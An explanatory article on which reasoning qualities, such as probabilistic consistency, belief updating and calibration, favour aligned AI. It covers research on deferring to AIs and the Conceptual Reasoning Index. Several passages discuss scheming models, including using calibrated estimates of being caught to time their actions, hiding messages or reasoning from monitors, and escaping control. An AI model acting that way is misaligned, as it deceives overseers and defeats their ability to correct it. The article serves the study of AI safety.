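# Defining reasoning qualities that favour aligned AI: probabilistic consistency, belief updating and calibration

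## What it means for a reasoning quality to favour aligned AI

AI safety studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. One part of it, alignment, aims to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already do some AI safety research, and a number of safety researchers expect AI to do most of it before long. How well these models reason therefore matters for safety, but better reasoning can either help or harm it. A model that can find the weak point in a plan for supervising AI systems is useful to the people who wrote the plan. If the model's goals conflict with theirs, the same skill helps it get around the supervision.

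Researchers call a technology dual-use if it has both beneficial and harmful uses. The AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* notes that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers, but that their added reasoning capacity may also make them better at deceiving people.

"Reasoning" covers many separate skills. A person can be good at algebra but bad at noticing when they are guessing. Some reasoning qualities, such as consistent probabilities or confidence that matches past accuracy, may help an aligned system more than a misaligned one. Testing this requires defining those qualities and what "favour" means, and finding ways to measure both in a language model.

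### The proposal to sort good reasoning qualities from bad ones

In mid-2026, a researcher who writes as WX addressed this question in a short research proposal, WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities*. WX assumes that AI reasoning will keep improving whatever safety researchers do, and cites an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026 as a sign of the pace. WX therefore wants researchers to steer that improvement. They would define the qualities they believe to be differentially important (more useful for safety than for harm), then measure them against differentially bad ones, with strategic deception as the main example. The result would be a benchmark, a standard set of scored test problems, on which a higher score means more of the good qualities.

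The proposal's sample question is how much an increase in probabilistic consistency also increases a model's propensity or capability to deceive. Propensity is how often a model deceives when it has the chance, and capability is how well it succeeds when it tries. A training method that raises only capability won't make the model deceive more often now, but it leaves overseers less protected if propensity later rises.

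WX wrote the proposal partly out of dissatisfaction with existing programmes. Caspar Oesterheld's team at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, works on conceptual reasoning, which means reasoning about questions that have little evidence and no answer that can be checked in practice. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, have asked for better strategic reasoning. WX grants that they all see a safety case for the work, but finds no explanation of why it would be differentially good for safety. WX also wants reasoning improved, has a strong intuition that someone can do it well, and wrote the proposal after other people pushed back on dual-use grounds.

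The complaint is only partly fair. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a research training programme's description of Oesterheld's project for applicants, does give a rationale. It concedes that many of the relevant skills cause AI risk and that companies train them anyway. The team therefore looks for skills that are good for the future on balance and that default training neglects or even damages, for example by teaching models to flatter their users. This explains why the work would otherwise go undone, but not why the neglected skills are good on balance, which was WX's question. The team saw this gap. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives a brief motivation for its benchmarks, and Cooper's version of the announcement on the online forum LessWrong adds that posts "properly arguing the case" were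 still to come.

A full case has since appeared. Its central claim is that better conceptual reasoning will speed up safety more than it speeds up scheming (an AI covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply). *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) quotes this claim and argues the opposite. WX's complaint about missing arguments is therefore out of date, but the call for measurement still stands because the quoted claim is an expectation rather than a measured result.

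The choice of what to measure in such a benchmark is important. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) counts good benchmarks among the more durable ways to improve an AI capability, because they can inspire people to work on beating them for a long time. A benchmark for a badly chosen quality would then speed up work on the wrong capability for just as long.

### Credences, evidence and scores

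The qualities in WX's proposal and most related work come from probability theory. A credence is the probability that a reasoner assigns to a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A forecaster who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70 per cent has a credence of 0.7 in rain.

Credences in related claims constrain one another through the probability axioms. No probability is below 0, and a claim that must be true has probability 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. The forecaster with 0.7 on rain must therefore have 0.3 on no rain. Other rules follow, among them

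P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Credences are probabilistically consistent, or "coherent" in many papers, when they jointly obey the axioms of probability. For example, someone who gives 0.5 to rain, 0.4 to strong wind and 0.2 to both together must give 0.7 to at least one of them happening. The axioms also imply that two things together can never be likelier than either alone. Cooper and colleagues test language models for this by asking one instance of a model for P(A) and another for P(A and B), then checking whether the second number is larger.

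Bayes' rule covers what should happen when evidence arrives. Write P(H | E) for the probability of a claim H given evidence E. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose an engineer has a credence of 0.3 (her prior) that a new patch broke a program. She runs a test that fails 80 per cent of the time if the patch is at fault and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't, and the test fails. Before she ran it, the probability that the patch was at fault and the test would fail was 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The probability that the patch was not at fault and the test would fail was 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The total probability of failure was therefore 0.38, so her new credence (the posterior) should be 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63.

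The calculation is easier in odds. A credence of 0.3 is odds of 3 to 7. The failure was four times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds become 12 to 7, which is again a credence of about 0.63. Only the ratio matters, so failure rates of 40 and 10 per cent would give the same result. A second failure, from an independent test of the same strength, would multiply the odds by four again, to 48 to 7, or about 0.87. Rerunning a test that always gives the same result on the same program would add nothing. An engineer who moves from 0.3 to 0.9 after the first failure has updated in the right direction but too far, treating the failure as 21 times as likely if the claim is true. One who moves only to 0.4 has updated too little, treating it as about one and a half times as likely.

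Calibration is the match between credences and outcomes. If a forecaster gives a credence of 0.8 to each of a hundred claims, roughly eighty should be true if the forecaster is calibrated. If only sixty are true, the forecaster is overconfident. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so it can't be judged from a single one. The choice of forecasts also matters, because overconfidence about medicine can cancel out underconfidence about sport when the two are pooled.

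The Brier score, the most familiar way of scoring probability forecasts, is the squared distance between the credence and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower is better, and a credence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. The Brier score rewards honest reporting. If a forecaster's real credence is 0.8, she expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 from reporting 0.8, but 0.2 from either exaggerating to 1 or hedging down to 0.6. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the real credence gives the best expected score. The incentive works only on a forecaster who aims for a good score, and a scheming model may prioritise another goal.

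All of this presupposes that one can get a credence out of a language model. There are several ways to do this, called elicitation procedures. Suppose a researcher asks a model how likely a claim is, and it answers 0.7. She then asks whether the claim is true, yes or no, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.85 as its next word. Next she samples twenty written answers, and twelve affirm the claim, which suggests 0.6. Finally, she offers the model choices between a prize if the claim is true and the same prize with a known chance, and it switches from one to the other when that chance is around 0.5. These numbers are invented, but nothing in the way language models work forces the four to agree. A finding that a model is inconsistent or badly calibrated is therefore a finding about the model under a particular elicitation procedure.

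### One quality does not bring the others

Consistency, calibration and accuracy are different properties of good probabilistic reasoning, as small examples can show.

A forecaster in a desert who gives 0.9 to rain and 0.1 to no rain every day violates no axiom of probability. If it rains on two days in a hundred, the forecaster's average Brier score is about 0.79, far worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 0.5. The axioms require credences to be consistent with each other, but not to match how often it rains.

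Calibration depends on what actually happens, but a perfectly calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Her Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). A colleague says 0.6 on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. He says 0.1 on the other 60, and it rains on 6. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his score is 0.15, entirely because he can tell which days are more likely to be wet. A researcher who reports only that a model is well calibrated therefore leaves out whether its forecasts are informative.

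Someone can also be accurate on average but inconsistent. Suppose a forecaster gives the three candidates in an election probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the favourite wins. Her average Brier score over the three questions is about 0.10 (lower is better), compared with 0.22 for a forecaster who knows nothing and gives each candidate a third. Yet her credences sum to 1.1, when they should sum to 1 because exactly one candidate will win. Subtracting a thirtieth from each would fix this and improve her average score whoever wins, but only by about 0.001. Repairing inconsistency can therefore raise accuracy, but the gain can be tiny compared with the gain from knowing more about the candidates.

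Updating is also a separate quality. The engineer who jumped from 0.3 to 0.9 had a credence of 0.7 that the patch was innocent before the test and 0.1 after it. Each pair of credences sums to 1, so they were consistent at both times, and the mistake was in how the engineer moved from the first pair to the second.

For a benchmark like WX's, this means a single score for "good reasoning" would obscure most of the useful information, because a model could raise its score by learning base rates and still update its beliefs badly.

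### Three senses of "favour"

People who disagree about whether a reasoning quality is good for safety are often making different comparisons. Three are useful to distinguish: the relative-progress test, the asymmetry test and the separability test. These labels are this reference's own, but most of the ideas are already in the literature.

A reasoning quality passes the relative-progress test if improving it brings safety work forward more than dangerous capabilities. For example, in a town where builders put up houses faster than inspectors can check them, faster lorries would help only the builders. A course in reading structural drawings would help both groups, but the inspectors more, so the backlog would shrink. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets a goal of this kind, which is to bring forward the date when AI can fully automate safety work relative to the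 dates of more dangerous milestones.

Forethought gives one reason to expect that a reasoning quality could favour aligned AI. Its essay distinguishes understanding the world (forecasting, policy, strategy, philosophy) from building new technology (coding, robotics, AI research itself). Building usually gets better feedback from experiments, is easier to model with precise mathematics, splits more easily into specialised parts, and is less often hindered by political bias. If different methods help with understanding and with building, one could advance understanding without advancing building as much. Forethought only suspects that this would be valuable, and the distinction is unclear in practice. Forecasting is one of the essay's central examples of understanding, but the MATS page lists "some kinds of forecasting" among the skills that contribute to AI risk.

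The main objection, made in *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a critical post on LessWrong, is that poor judgement about evidence, weakness at messy conceptual reasoning and unreliability on tasks without a known answer may hold back ordinary AI research as much as safety research. Progress on any of them would then help both. The post also argues that an improvement can leave less time for other safety measures even if it speeds up safety research more. Suppose AI will be able to automate safety research in 2031 and will reach some dangerous milestone in 2030. An improvement that moves the first date to 2029 and the second to the middle of 2029 passes the relative-progress test, because safety research is now automated before the milestone. But people campaigning for a pause or building ways to verify who is using how much computing power would have at least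 six months less to do it.

Leaving timing aside, a quality passes the asymmetry test if it adds more to the benefit from an aligned system than to the danger from a misaligned one. For example, tidy ledgers make an honest bookkeeper more useful, but when an embezzler keeps them, they mostly help the auditor. Thorough knowledge of tax law is different because it makes an honest bookkeeper better but also makes an embezzler harder to catch.

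Strategic skill looks more like tax law. Wei Dai (2026), in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, suggests that strategically competent AIs might see that it is too dangerous to let AI systems build their own successors, and might help people arrange a pause. Dai recommends this path to those who are fairly confident that AIs near human level will be aligned, and warns that with misaligned AIs the effort could backfire, since better strategy makes a takeover easier. The condition matters, as a line of algebra shows. Let q be the probability that the system is aligned, b the extra benefit from the quality if it is, and h the extra harm if it isn't. The expected gain is

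q × b − (1 − q) × h.

At q = 0.5 this is positive exactly when b is larger than h, which is the asymmetry test. At q = 0.9 the benefit only has to exceed a ninth of the harm, while at q = 0.2 it has to be more than four times the harm. Two people who agree about what a quality does can therefore still disagree about whether to improve it, because they assign different values to q.

The sum also treats q as fixed, but it may not be. According to williawa, the AIs worth worrying about are already somewhat misaligned, and weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of why they don't scheme. If so, improving their reasoning may lower q. The post *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* describes a tension in the other direction, in which training an AI to be aligned may suppress or distort good philosophical reasoning, because a philosophically competent AI should arguably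 be uncertain about its own values and keep its options open instead of simply serving people. Others are less worried about scheming. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* considers the idea that AI slop, plausible-looking work that is wrong, is the likelier route to disaster, and infers that capability and alignment researchers would then have converging interests. On that view, better reasoning removes the danger directly and h is a minor term.

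It is hard to judge whether calibration passes the asymmetry test, because it can help both aligned and scheming models. An aligned assistant with calibrated credences can tell its users which of its conclusions to check, while a scheming model with calibrated credences about its own chance of getting caught can better choose when to act. If the schemer puts that chance at 5 per cent when the truth is 40 per cent, its overconfidence protects its overseers. One possible solution is to distinguish the credences a model reports from those it acts on. Forethought makes a related distinction between knowledge that developers can use for their own goals and knowledge that AIs can use for theirs. Calibrated reports are useful to overseers, but experiments are needed to find out whether training for them also improves the private estimates a schemer would act on.

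The separability test is whether a quality can be raised without changing general capability (what is common to a model's scores across many unrelated benchmarks) or deception. For example, teaching a pupil to signal at every turn doesn't produce a better getaway driver, but teaching the pupil to corner at speed would. WX's sample question about consistency and deception is about separability, and experiments on it have to change one quality and then measure the others again.

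*Differential acceleration* doubts that such narrow changes are possible, and some history supports that doubt. Training on logic problems has improved models on unrelated mathematics benchmarks. The instruction to "think step by step" looked like a modest way to get more careful answers, but it worked almost everywhere and helped lead to today's reasoning models. The post says its conclusion would change if there were successful examples of accelerating a narrow capability in language models with no general mechanism behind it. There is some evidence that desirable traits can at least improve together. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that a model trained on a set of traits, including truthfulness and epistemic humility, improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks for deception, honesty, flattery and other behaviour. Because the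 researchers trained the traits together, the result can't be attributed to humility or any other single trait.

A quality can pass one of these tests and fail another because each test compares different things. Suppose a developer finds that a model's claims at 0.9 are true only 70 per cent of the time, and adds a rule that rewrites 0.9 as 0.7 before anyone sees it. The displayed credences are now better calibrated, and the model is no more capable or deceptive than before. This is a very clear case of separability, but it may do almost nothing to speed up safety research. Strategic competence, by contrast, could help safety planning more than it helps engineering and still be highly undesirable in a misaligned system.

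Both critics oppose accelerating conceptual reasoning. The post on differential acceleration does so largely on the grounds that improving conceptual reasoning would probably raise general capability too. williawa considers weakness at conceptual reasoning almost independent of overall capability, but argues that this weakness is keeping current systems safe. An experiment showing that conceptual reasoning is cleanly separable from general capability would remove much of the first objection but support a premise of the second.

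## The proposal to improve AI judgement on questions nobody can check

The case for better conceptual reasoning is based on a forecast that AI companies will leave more and more decisions to AIs. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny make this forecast in Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AIs. They expect this because a company that insists on human approval will fall behind its competitors. Some of the decisions left to AIs will depend on questions whose answers nobody can check in time, such as whether a new training method is safe to use on a much more capable model. An AI that answers such questions badly can cause a disaster even if it isn't scheming.

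### Deference and the reasons for it

There are two broad ways to use a powerful AI that might be misaligned. Under control, overseers assume the AI is scheming and restrict it so tightly that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Under deference, also called handoff, they trust the AI's work without checking most of it. Greenblatt and Stastny use "full deference" to mean that AIs build and align their own successors, deal with outside dangers such as a reckless competitor, and make the strategic decisions. A company can also defer on only some tasks, for example by letting AIs run alignment experiments unsupervised while people decide when to train the next model.

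Greenblatt and Stastny give two reasons for deferring to AIs. First, checking is slow. The essay imagines thousands of AIs or more, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed, and people can't read that much research, let alone judge it. Second, control stops working at some level of capability, because overseers can't be sure of stopping an AI that is much better than they are at finding ways round them. A company that reaches this point has to halt or trust its AIs. Greenblatt and Stastny would greatly prefer to gain more time, and they warn that deferring in a rush carries huge risks. They think it is probably the best strategy left to a company that can't gain time, but the essay doesn't argue for this. Anyone who thinks such a company should simply stop will find the rest of the argument much less persuasive.

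The essay focuses on making AIs good enough at the work and mostly leaves the prevention of scheming to other research. The first AIs don't need to be perfect, since part of their job is to make later AIs more trustworthy. An AI that can recognise its own weaknesses can correct them in its successor, which can do the same in turn, but one that falls short may pass on errors it can't detect. Greenblatt and Stastny call the range of starting points that allow this improvement the Basin of Good Deference. They are fairly confident that something like it exists, but don't know how hard it is to reach. They tentatively put the chance of success above 90 per cent if the AIs start well, even with only about a month's lead over more dangerous developers. This is a personal estimate, which the essay prints with a question mark.

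### Why weaker AIs are safer to trust

Redwood Research's essay recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than they need to be to automate safety research and strategy. That probably means AIs that think no better than top human experts, though much faster. The main reason is that, according to the essay, more capable AIs will probably be more likely to scheme and better at hiding it, especially if they can do a lot of reasoning that leaves no readable trace. Weaker AIs are also easier to oversee during training, and they do less damage if someone steals them.

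A smarter AI would be riskier but would finish the job sooner. Greenblatt and Stastny argue that this extra speed matters little if people need months to prepare for the handover. Their argument is weaker when there is more work to do. A year's worth of human work takes 18 days at 20 times human speed and less than a day at 500 times, which is a small difference after three months of preparation. Twenty-five years' worth takes 15 months at 20 times and 18 days at 500 times, and that difference could decide the outcome. Their second argument is stronger in that case. They say the first AIs can work out for themselves whether to hand over to a more capable AI, with far more thinking time than people would have.

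This recommendation probably goes against a company's instincts. Trusting a moderately capable AI sounds more frightening than building a stronger one, so executives may keep scaling up their models and put off the handover.

The weaker AI must also have good judgement on uncheckable questions. If that judgement appears only in very capable models, the company has to build one and accept the added risk of scheming. Improving conceptual reasoning early is an attempt to avoid this.

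### Deference-goodness and the capability profile

Greenblatt and Stastny use "deference-goodness" for improvements that make AIs more effective and better aligned on these tasks by more than a general rise in capability would. Work that only reduces the chance of serious misalignment doesn't count. One component is broad alignment, meaning that an AI faithfully pursues its developers' interests even on huge, open-ended tasks whose results they can't check. The other is the capability profile, the pattern of an AI's strengths and weaknesses. Two models can have the same average benchmark score even if one is excellent at coding but very poor at spotting circular arguments.

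Greenblatt and Stastny want an AI that is good at working on messy conceptual problems, anticipating safety issues, and making strategic decisions with little feedback. They also want it to have good epistemics, meaning that it forms and revises its beliefs well. They would try to make it good at forecasting, calibrated across many domains, open-minded and free of motivated reasoning, to a superhuman degree if possible. Developers could also train an AI to update by the right amount on many kinds of evidence, which might remove many human biases at once. The essay doesn't mention probabilistic consistency by name. An AI with these habits might be easier for an adversary to mislead, for instance with planted evidence, but Greenblatt and Stastny expect that this can be solved by having the AI allow for the possibility that someone is trying to fool it.

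Greenblatt and Stastny think it would probably be enough for AIs to match the judgement of thoughtful people in the field. They name Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, who disagree enormously with one another about AI risk. Many people take such disagreement as evidence that getting these questions right is very hard. Greenblatt and Stastny reply that wrong turns would mostly slow the work, perhaps by a factor of five, and that human researchers doing the same work would disagree just as much. The comparison with human researchers is an argument only against plans that rely on them, and Greenblatt and Stastny accept that it doesn't show the absolute risk is low.

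This kind of judgement is hard to train because nobody can grade it reliably. Redwood Research's essay suggests using tasks that call for similar skills but have scorable answers, such as forecasting or playing a game without knowing how it works. Developers would then have to test which of these skills carry over to questions nobody can check. To evaluate the result, researchers could ask an AI to reproduce the findings of unpublished conceptual research, which it can't have memorised.

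When human experts grade an AI's answers, the AI may learn to reproduce their mistakes. One proposed check is to train some models with deliberately worse grading. If models trained by hurried graders do much worse on careful tests than models trained by patient ones, the quality of grading matters, and even the patient graders are probably teaching some errors.

A company also has to maintain these qualities as its AIs improve. Greenblatt and Stastny define the deference-goodness tax as the research effort needed to keep AIs fit for deference, as a share of the effort spent on making them more capable. If a capability gain takes 100 days of research and the tax is 50 per cent, the company needs another 50 days before it can safely rely on the new model. At 1,000 per cent it needs another 1,000 days, far longer than the lead of a few months that Greenblatt and Stastny have in mind. They think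 the tax could be negligible or this large.

### One company's choices in a simple model

A later forum post summarises the argument in a diagram of one company's choices. The company is fairly careful, leads its competitors by one to twelve months, and has AIs that look aligned on everything it can check. It wants to minimise the sum of two risks: that a competitor causes a catastrophe, and that its own AIs are scheming and escape its control. It can decide how long to keep training larger models, how much of its remaining lead to spend on testing for scheming, and how closely people check the AIs at work. A larger model does better conceptual work, but it is more dangerous if it schemes, and training it leaves less time for everything else. Closer checking reduces the danger from scheming AIs but slows the work needed to deal with the competitor.

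Suppose the competitor is three months from disaster, and preventing it takes intellectual work that would occupy people for 25 to 125 years. The AIs would have to do this work 100 to 500 times as fast as people. If people check everything, even with good tools, the work can go perhaps ten times as fast, so the company has to defer to its AIs. These figures are the post's guesses. If a tenfold speed-up were enough, the company could keep supervising its AIs, and the case for deference would be much weaker.

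Now suppose that safety researchers produce better training tasks for conceptual reasoning. A little algebra shows what has to happen for this to reduce the danger from scheming. Put model size, conceptual ability and scheming ability on one arbitrary scale. Let the new tasks add B points to a model's conceptual ability and a fraction t of that to its scheming ability. A model of size s then has

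conceptual ability = s + B

scheming ability = s + t × B.

Without the boost, a company that needs 100 points of conceptual ability has to train a model of size 100, which also has 100 points of scheming ability. With B = 20 and t = 0.3, a model of size 80 is enough, and its scheming ability is 86. The boost makes this model better at scheming than an unboosted model of the same size, but the company no longer needs the larger, more dangerous model and has more time left for testing. According to the post, t is probably below 1 because successful scheming also needs other skills, such as hiding messages in ordinary text or reasoning without leaving a trace.

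The benefit depends on the company training a smaller model. If it instead trains until a fixed date, it ends up with a model of size 100, conceptual ability of 120 and scheming ability of 106. A company between these extremes gives up size equal to a share f of the boost. Its model's scheming ability is then 100 − (f − t) × B, which is below 100 only if f is larger than t. With t = 0.3, a company that keeps more than 70 per cent of the boost as extra ability therefore makes the scheming problem worse, though its AIs will deal with the competitor more effectively.

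The post gives several other conditions under which the argument fails. The leading company may not be careful. It may never hand over to AIs, in which case human checking limits how much work gets done and the boost mostly adds to the danger from schemers. Larger models may scheme less, perhaps because they can learn from fewer examples, which developers can then grade more carefully. A boost would also help executives or officials who want to use AIs to seize power, since a coup needs strategy and forecasting, and the plotters may control the safeguards. An early catastrophe may be worse than a late one, because it removes the chance that governments act or that the competitor stumbles. If outsiders publish their benchmarks, the competitor can use them too, and the careful company's lead shrinks.

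The assumptions about the company's behaviour look the weakest, because every competitor gives it a reason to keep the larger model. The post does not claim that its own model is rigorous, and it warns against acting on long chains of assumptions like this one.

### Whether safety and danger depend on the same skill

The diagram is based on the assumption that a boost to conceptual reasoning can be fairly specific, without improving other abilities as much. Critics of differential acceleration disagree, arguing that poor judgement also holds back ordinary AI research. The same dispute appears in a debate about AI slop, where one side suggests that research against slop could bring abilities useful for safety forward by three days for every day it brings dangerous abilities forward. The other side puts the ratio at one to one.

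Suppose a dangerous milestone is due 100 days before AIs can automate safety research. If improving the AIs brings automated safety research forward by three days for each day it brings the milestone forward, then bringing the milestone forward by 50 days brings the research forward by 150, and the two arrive together. If the ratio is one to one, the gap stays at 100 days however much the AIs improve, and people have less time to prepare.

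The argument for one to one is that a dangerous AI must be able to form correct and coherent views of complicated matters in any field, and an AI that can do this doesn't produce slop. An AI that produces slop is weak, and no better at taking over than at solving alignment. If the ability to form such views is necessary for superintelligence, capability researchers will develop it anyway, so safety researchers might as well work on something else.

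Supporters of work against slop reply that capability research gets much quicker feedback than safety research. If an AI proposes a thousand ways to speed up training and ten of them work, the company can test them all and keep the ten. It can't do this with a thousand proposals for keeping a far more capable successor safe, because a failed test might itself be a catastrophe. An AI could therefore be good enough to improve its successors while giving persuasive but wrong answers about their safety. Its abilities would drop sharply just beyond the tasks people can test, but people would still trust it there because it did so well on the tests. Reducing slop would make the drop more gradual, or at least produce an AI that admits when it doesn't know.

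This reply gives a reason to doubt that the ratio is exactly one to one, but no reason to think it is three to one. Neither side measured anything. Those who favour the work also concede that it would speed up capabilities. They accept this because they expect slop to be a major cause of disaster and assume that companies would listen to an AI that said "I don't know". If companies would press on regardless, the argument is much weaker.

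*A note about differential technological development* rejects most claims that a piece of research is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capabilities. In its example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, but the rest consists of four separate pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. A discovery that halves the parallel part but also brings the arrival of dangerous AI forward from 26 years away to 24 would save 450 person-years, yet alignment would fail because the 25-year pieces wouldn't be finished in time. A comment on the note adds that such estimates are loose enough to support any conclusion, and that researchers will be inclined to conclude that their own work is beneficial.

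Supporters of deference have a partial answer, since fast AIs also shorten the time that sequential thinking takes. At 50 times human speed, 25 years of human thought would take six months. Speed doesn't help with work that has to wait for slow experiments or for governments.

Critics also see a tension in how supporters describe the project. Supporters tend to say that outsiders can make real progress on conceptual reasoning because companies neglect it. But when someone raises the danger of speeding up AI, supporters often reply that companies have already found all the easy improvements. These two claims are hard to reconcile if conceptual reasoning is also useful for building more capable AI.

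Redwood Research's account of commercial incentives only partly resolves this tension. A company and its customers quickly learn whether its model writes working code, but it takes much longer to learn whether the model gave sound advice about the next ten years. Companies may therefore miss easy improvements in that sort of judgement even after making the easy improvements elsewhere. This would happen only if the missed improvements did little for the tasks that companies do measure, which the critics doubt. The essay also acknowledges that commercial work on harder tasks may produce methods that solve much of the problem without outside help.

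### Whether trust is scarcer than skill

A company that hands its alignment research to an AI needs the AI to be both good at the research and trustworthy. Critics of differential acceleration expect general progress to make AI good enough at the research, and they worry much more about trust. Current models sometimes flatter their users, give dishonest answers or depart from the character their developers tried to give them, and more intensive training may make this worse. Better reasoning would then improve an AI that still should not be given the research. The critics argue that direct work on alignment would help a handover at least as much and would usually speed up AI less.

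The strength of this objection depends on the developer. On the default course, Greenblatt and Stastny expect somewhat more of the risk from deference to come from AIs that lack wisdom, competence or sufficient alignment than from scheming. For a developer that tries hard and has months of lead, they expect scheming to account for most of the remaining risk. The company in the diagram is the second kind of developer, so by their estimate its main problem is trust. Better conceptual reasoning can still help that company with trust, but only by letting it use a smaller model.

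A commenter on the diagram thinks it leaves out the most worrying cases. The post assumes that an AI which has passed its tests is either broadly aligned or already scheming. The commenter adds AIs whose goals look harmless until they pursue them very hard, and AIs whose goals are thoroughly opposed to ours but whose thinking is too disjointed for them to have realised it. For example, an AI might have a drive to get high marks from its graders and a separate habit of being helpful. It behaves well as long as it never works out what it would do if nobody could stop it from setting its own marks, but better conceptual reasoning makes it more likely to work this out. In such AIs, the tendency to scheme rises directly with conceptual reasoning, so the commenter would keep that ability as low as possible for any given level of other abilities.

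The diagram post offers a partial reply. Even if a boost to conceptual ability also improves scheming, an AI that reaches a given level of conceptual ability with the boost is smaller, and less able to scheme, than one that reaches it without. But the two would be about equally likely to discover that their goals differ from their developers'. The commenter also asks why anyone should aim for a fixed level of conceptual ability, unless the plan is for AIs to solve alignment more or less in one go. Supporters of an early handover have a plan close to that.

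Another reply is that it is safer to improve conceptual reasoning early, before models can hide any bad goals it leads them to discover. Today's models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, and they aren't very good at concealing their intentions. If some of them discover bad goals now, their developers have a decent chance of noticing. This is fairly persuasive, but it assumes that developers who notice will correct the cause. If they only train the model to stop writing such thoughts down, the next case will be harder to catch.

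### AIs that advise people to stop

Some proposals don't require an AI that can solve alignment. In Wei Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, AIs would only have to help people arrange a pause in AI development. Dai previously wanted to make AIs better at philosophy, so that aligned AIs could guide people through the transition to more powerful ones, but came to think this may be too hard. High-level strategy has some of the same difficulties, since there is little real-world feedback and training depends on human evaluations. It may still be easier, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and developers already train AIs on smaller strategic problems.

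Dai would rather have AIs argue for a pause than refuse to do capability research. Refusing goes against what an AI's developers intend, and a company can probably train that behaviour away. An AI that gives advice leaves the decision to people, who can take the advice to other companies and governments.

Strategic competence may not need special attention. One commenter under Dai's post expects AIs to pass this level easily, and another expects strategic competence to improve along with current work on capabilities. If they are right, safety researchers would contribute little to the improvement. A harder problem is that many people already think it would be a mistake to build superintelligence now, and they haven't been able to coordinate. An AI that agrees with them helps only if its advice is more influential than theirs.

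A warning from AI advisers might carry more weight if everyone received it. Suppose two companies would each rather stop than race, provided the other stops too. If trustworthy AI advisers tell both that the next step is too dangerous, and each knows the other has heard this, both can stop. If one company's model warns of danger and the other's gives reassurance, the first company has to expect the other to continue, and may race as well. For this to work, each company's AI advisers would need to be well calibrated and honest about risks, including those their own developers create.

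Good advice about unprecedented events also has to be based on very little data. Current AIs usually need far more examples than people do, and they excel where developers can supply them, as in mathematics and coding. Teaching an AI to learn good judgement from few examples could make it better at almost everything, which would fail the separability test. Developers could instead collect more examples of good judgement in fields with little data, or leave the model unchanged and build a better process around it, such as a structured debate between several models. The same choice applies to the better strategic reasoning that Forethought calls for, since few historical cases resemble the arrival of advanced AI.

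Companies may not want such advisers in any case. Greenblatt and Stastny point out that an AI with good epistemics might conclude that its own developer is behaving recklessly, and an honest one would tell the staff. This gives the company a reason to train away either the honesty or the good epistemics. The company could instead build an AI that understands the situation but is tactful about when to mention it, which they call a somewhat scary strategy. People relying on that AI's stated credences could no longer assume that it acts on them.

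## The Conceptual Reasoning Index and its consistency test

The Conceptual Reasoning Index is a score for tracking whether AI judgement improves on questions nobody can check. A team at Redwood Research published it in August 2026, working with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It combines three benchmarks. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) makes up 60 per cent of the score and tests how well a model judges arguments. DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) makes up 20 per cent and tests reasoning about an unusual kind of decision problem. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) makes up the other 20 per cent and tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other.

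### Marking arguments instead of conclusions

Nobody can write an answer key for whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, so Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) grade arguments instead of conclusions in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is nearly irrelevant to someone who defends the theory only for finite cases.

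Each item in LMCA pairs a text that defends a position with an argument against that position. An expert marks the argument from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Centrality is how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the argument refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the share of the position that the argument refutes. For example, an argument that half refutes a claim on which half the case depends gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The expert also marks correctness, clarity, irrelevant material and whether the argument keeps to a single issue. The overall mark starts from the product of centrality and strength, then goes up for insight and down for errors or padding.

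One text contains an argument that supposedly derives a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails, though it sounds right, because the premise only reports what someone believes, and a person who rejects morality could accept it. Two experts gave it an overall mark of 0 and a third gave it 0.05. A better objection is that the moral claim is in the second premise, because anyone who calls all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true is endorsing her moral beliefs too. The experts gave this one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the first objection 0.9. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong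 verdict after little reasoning.

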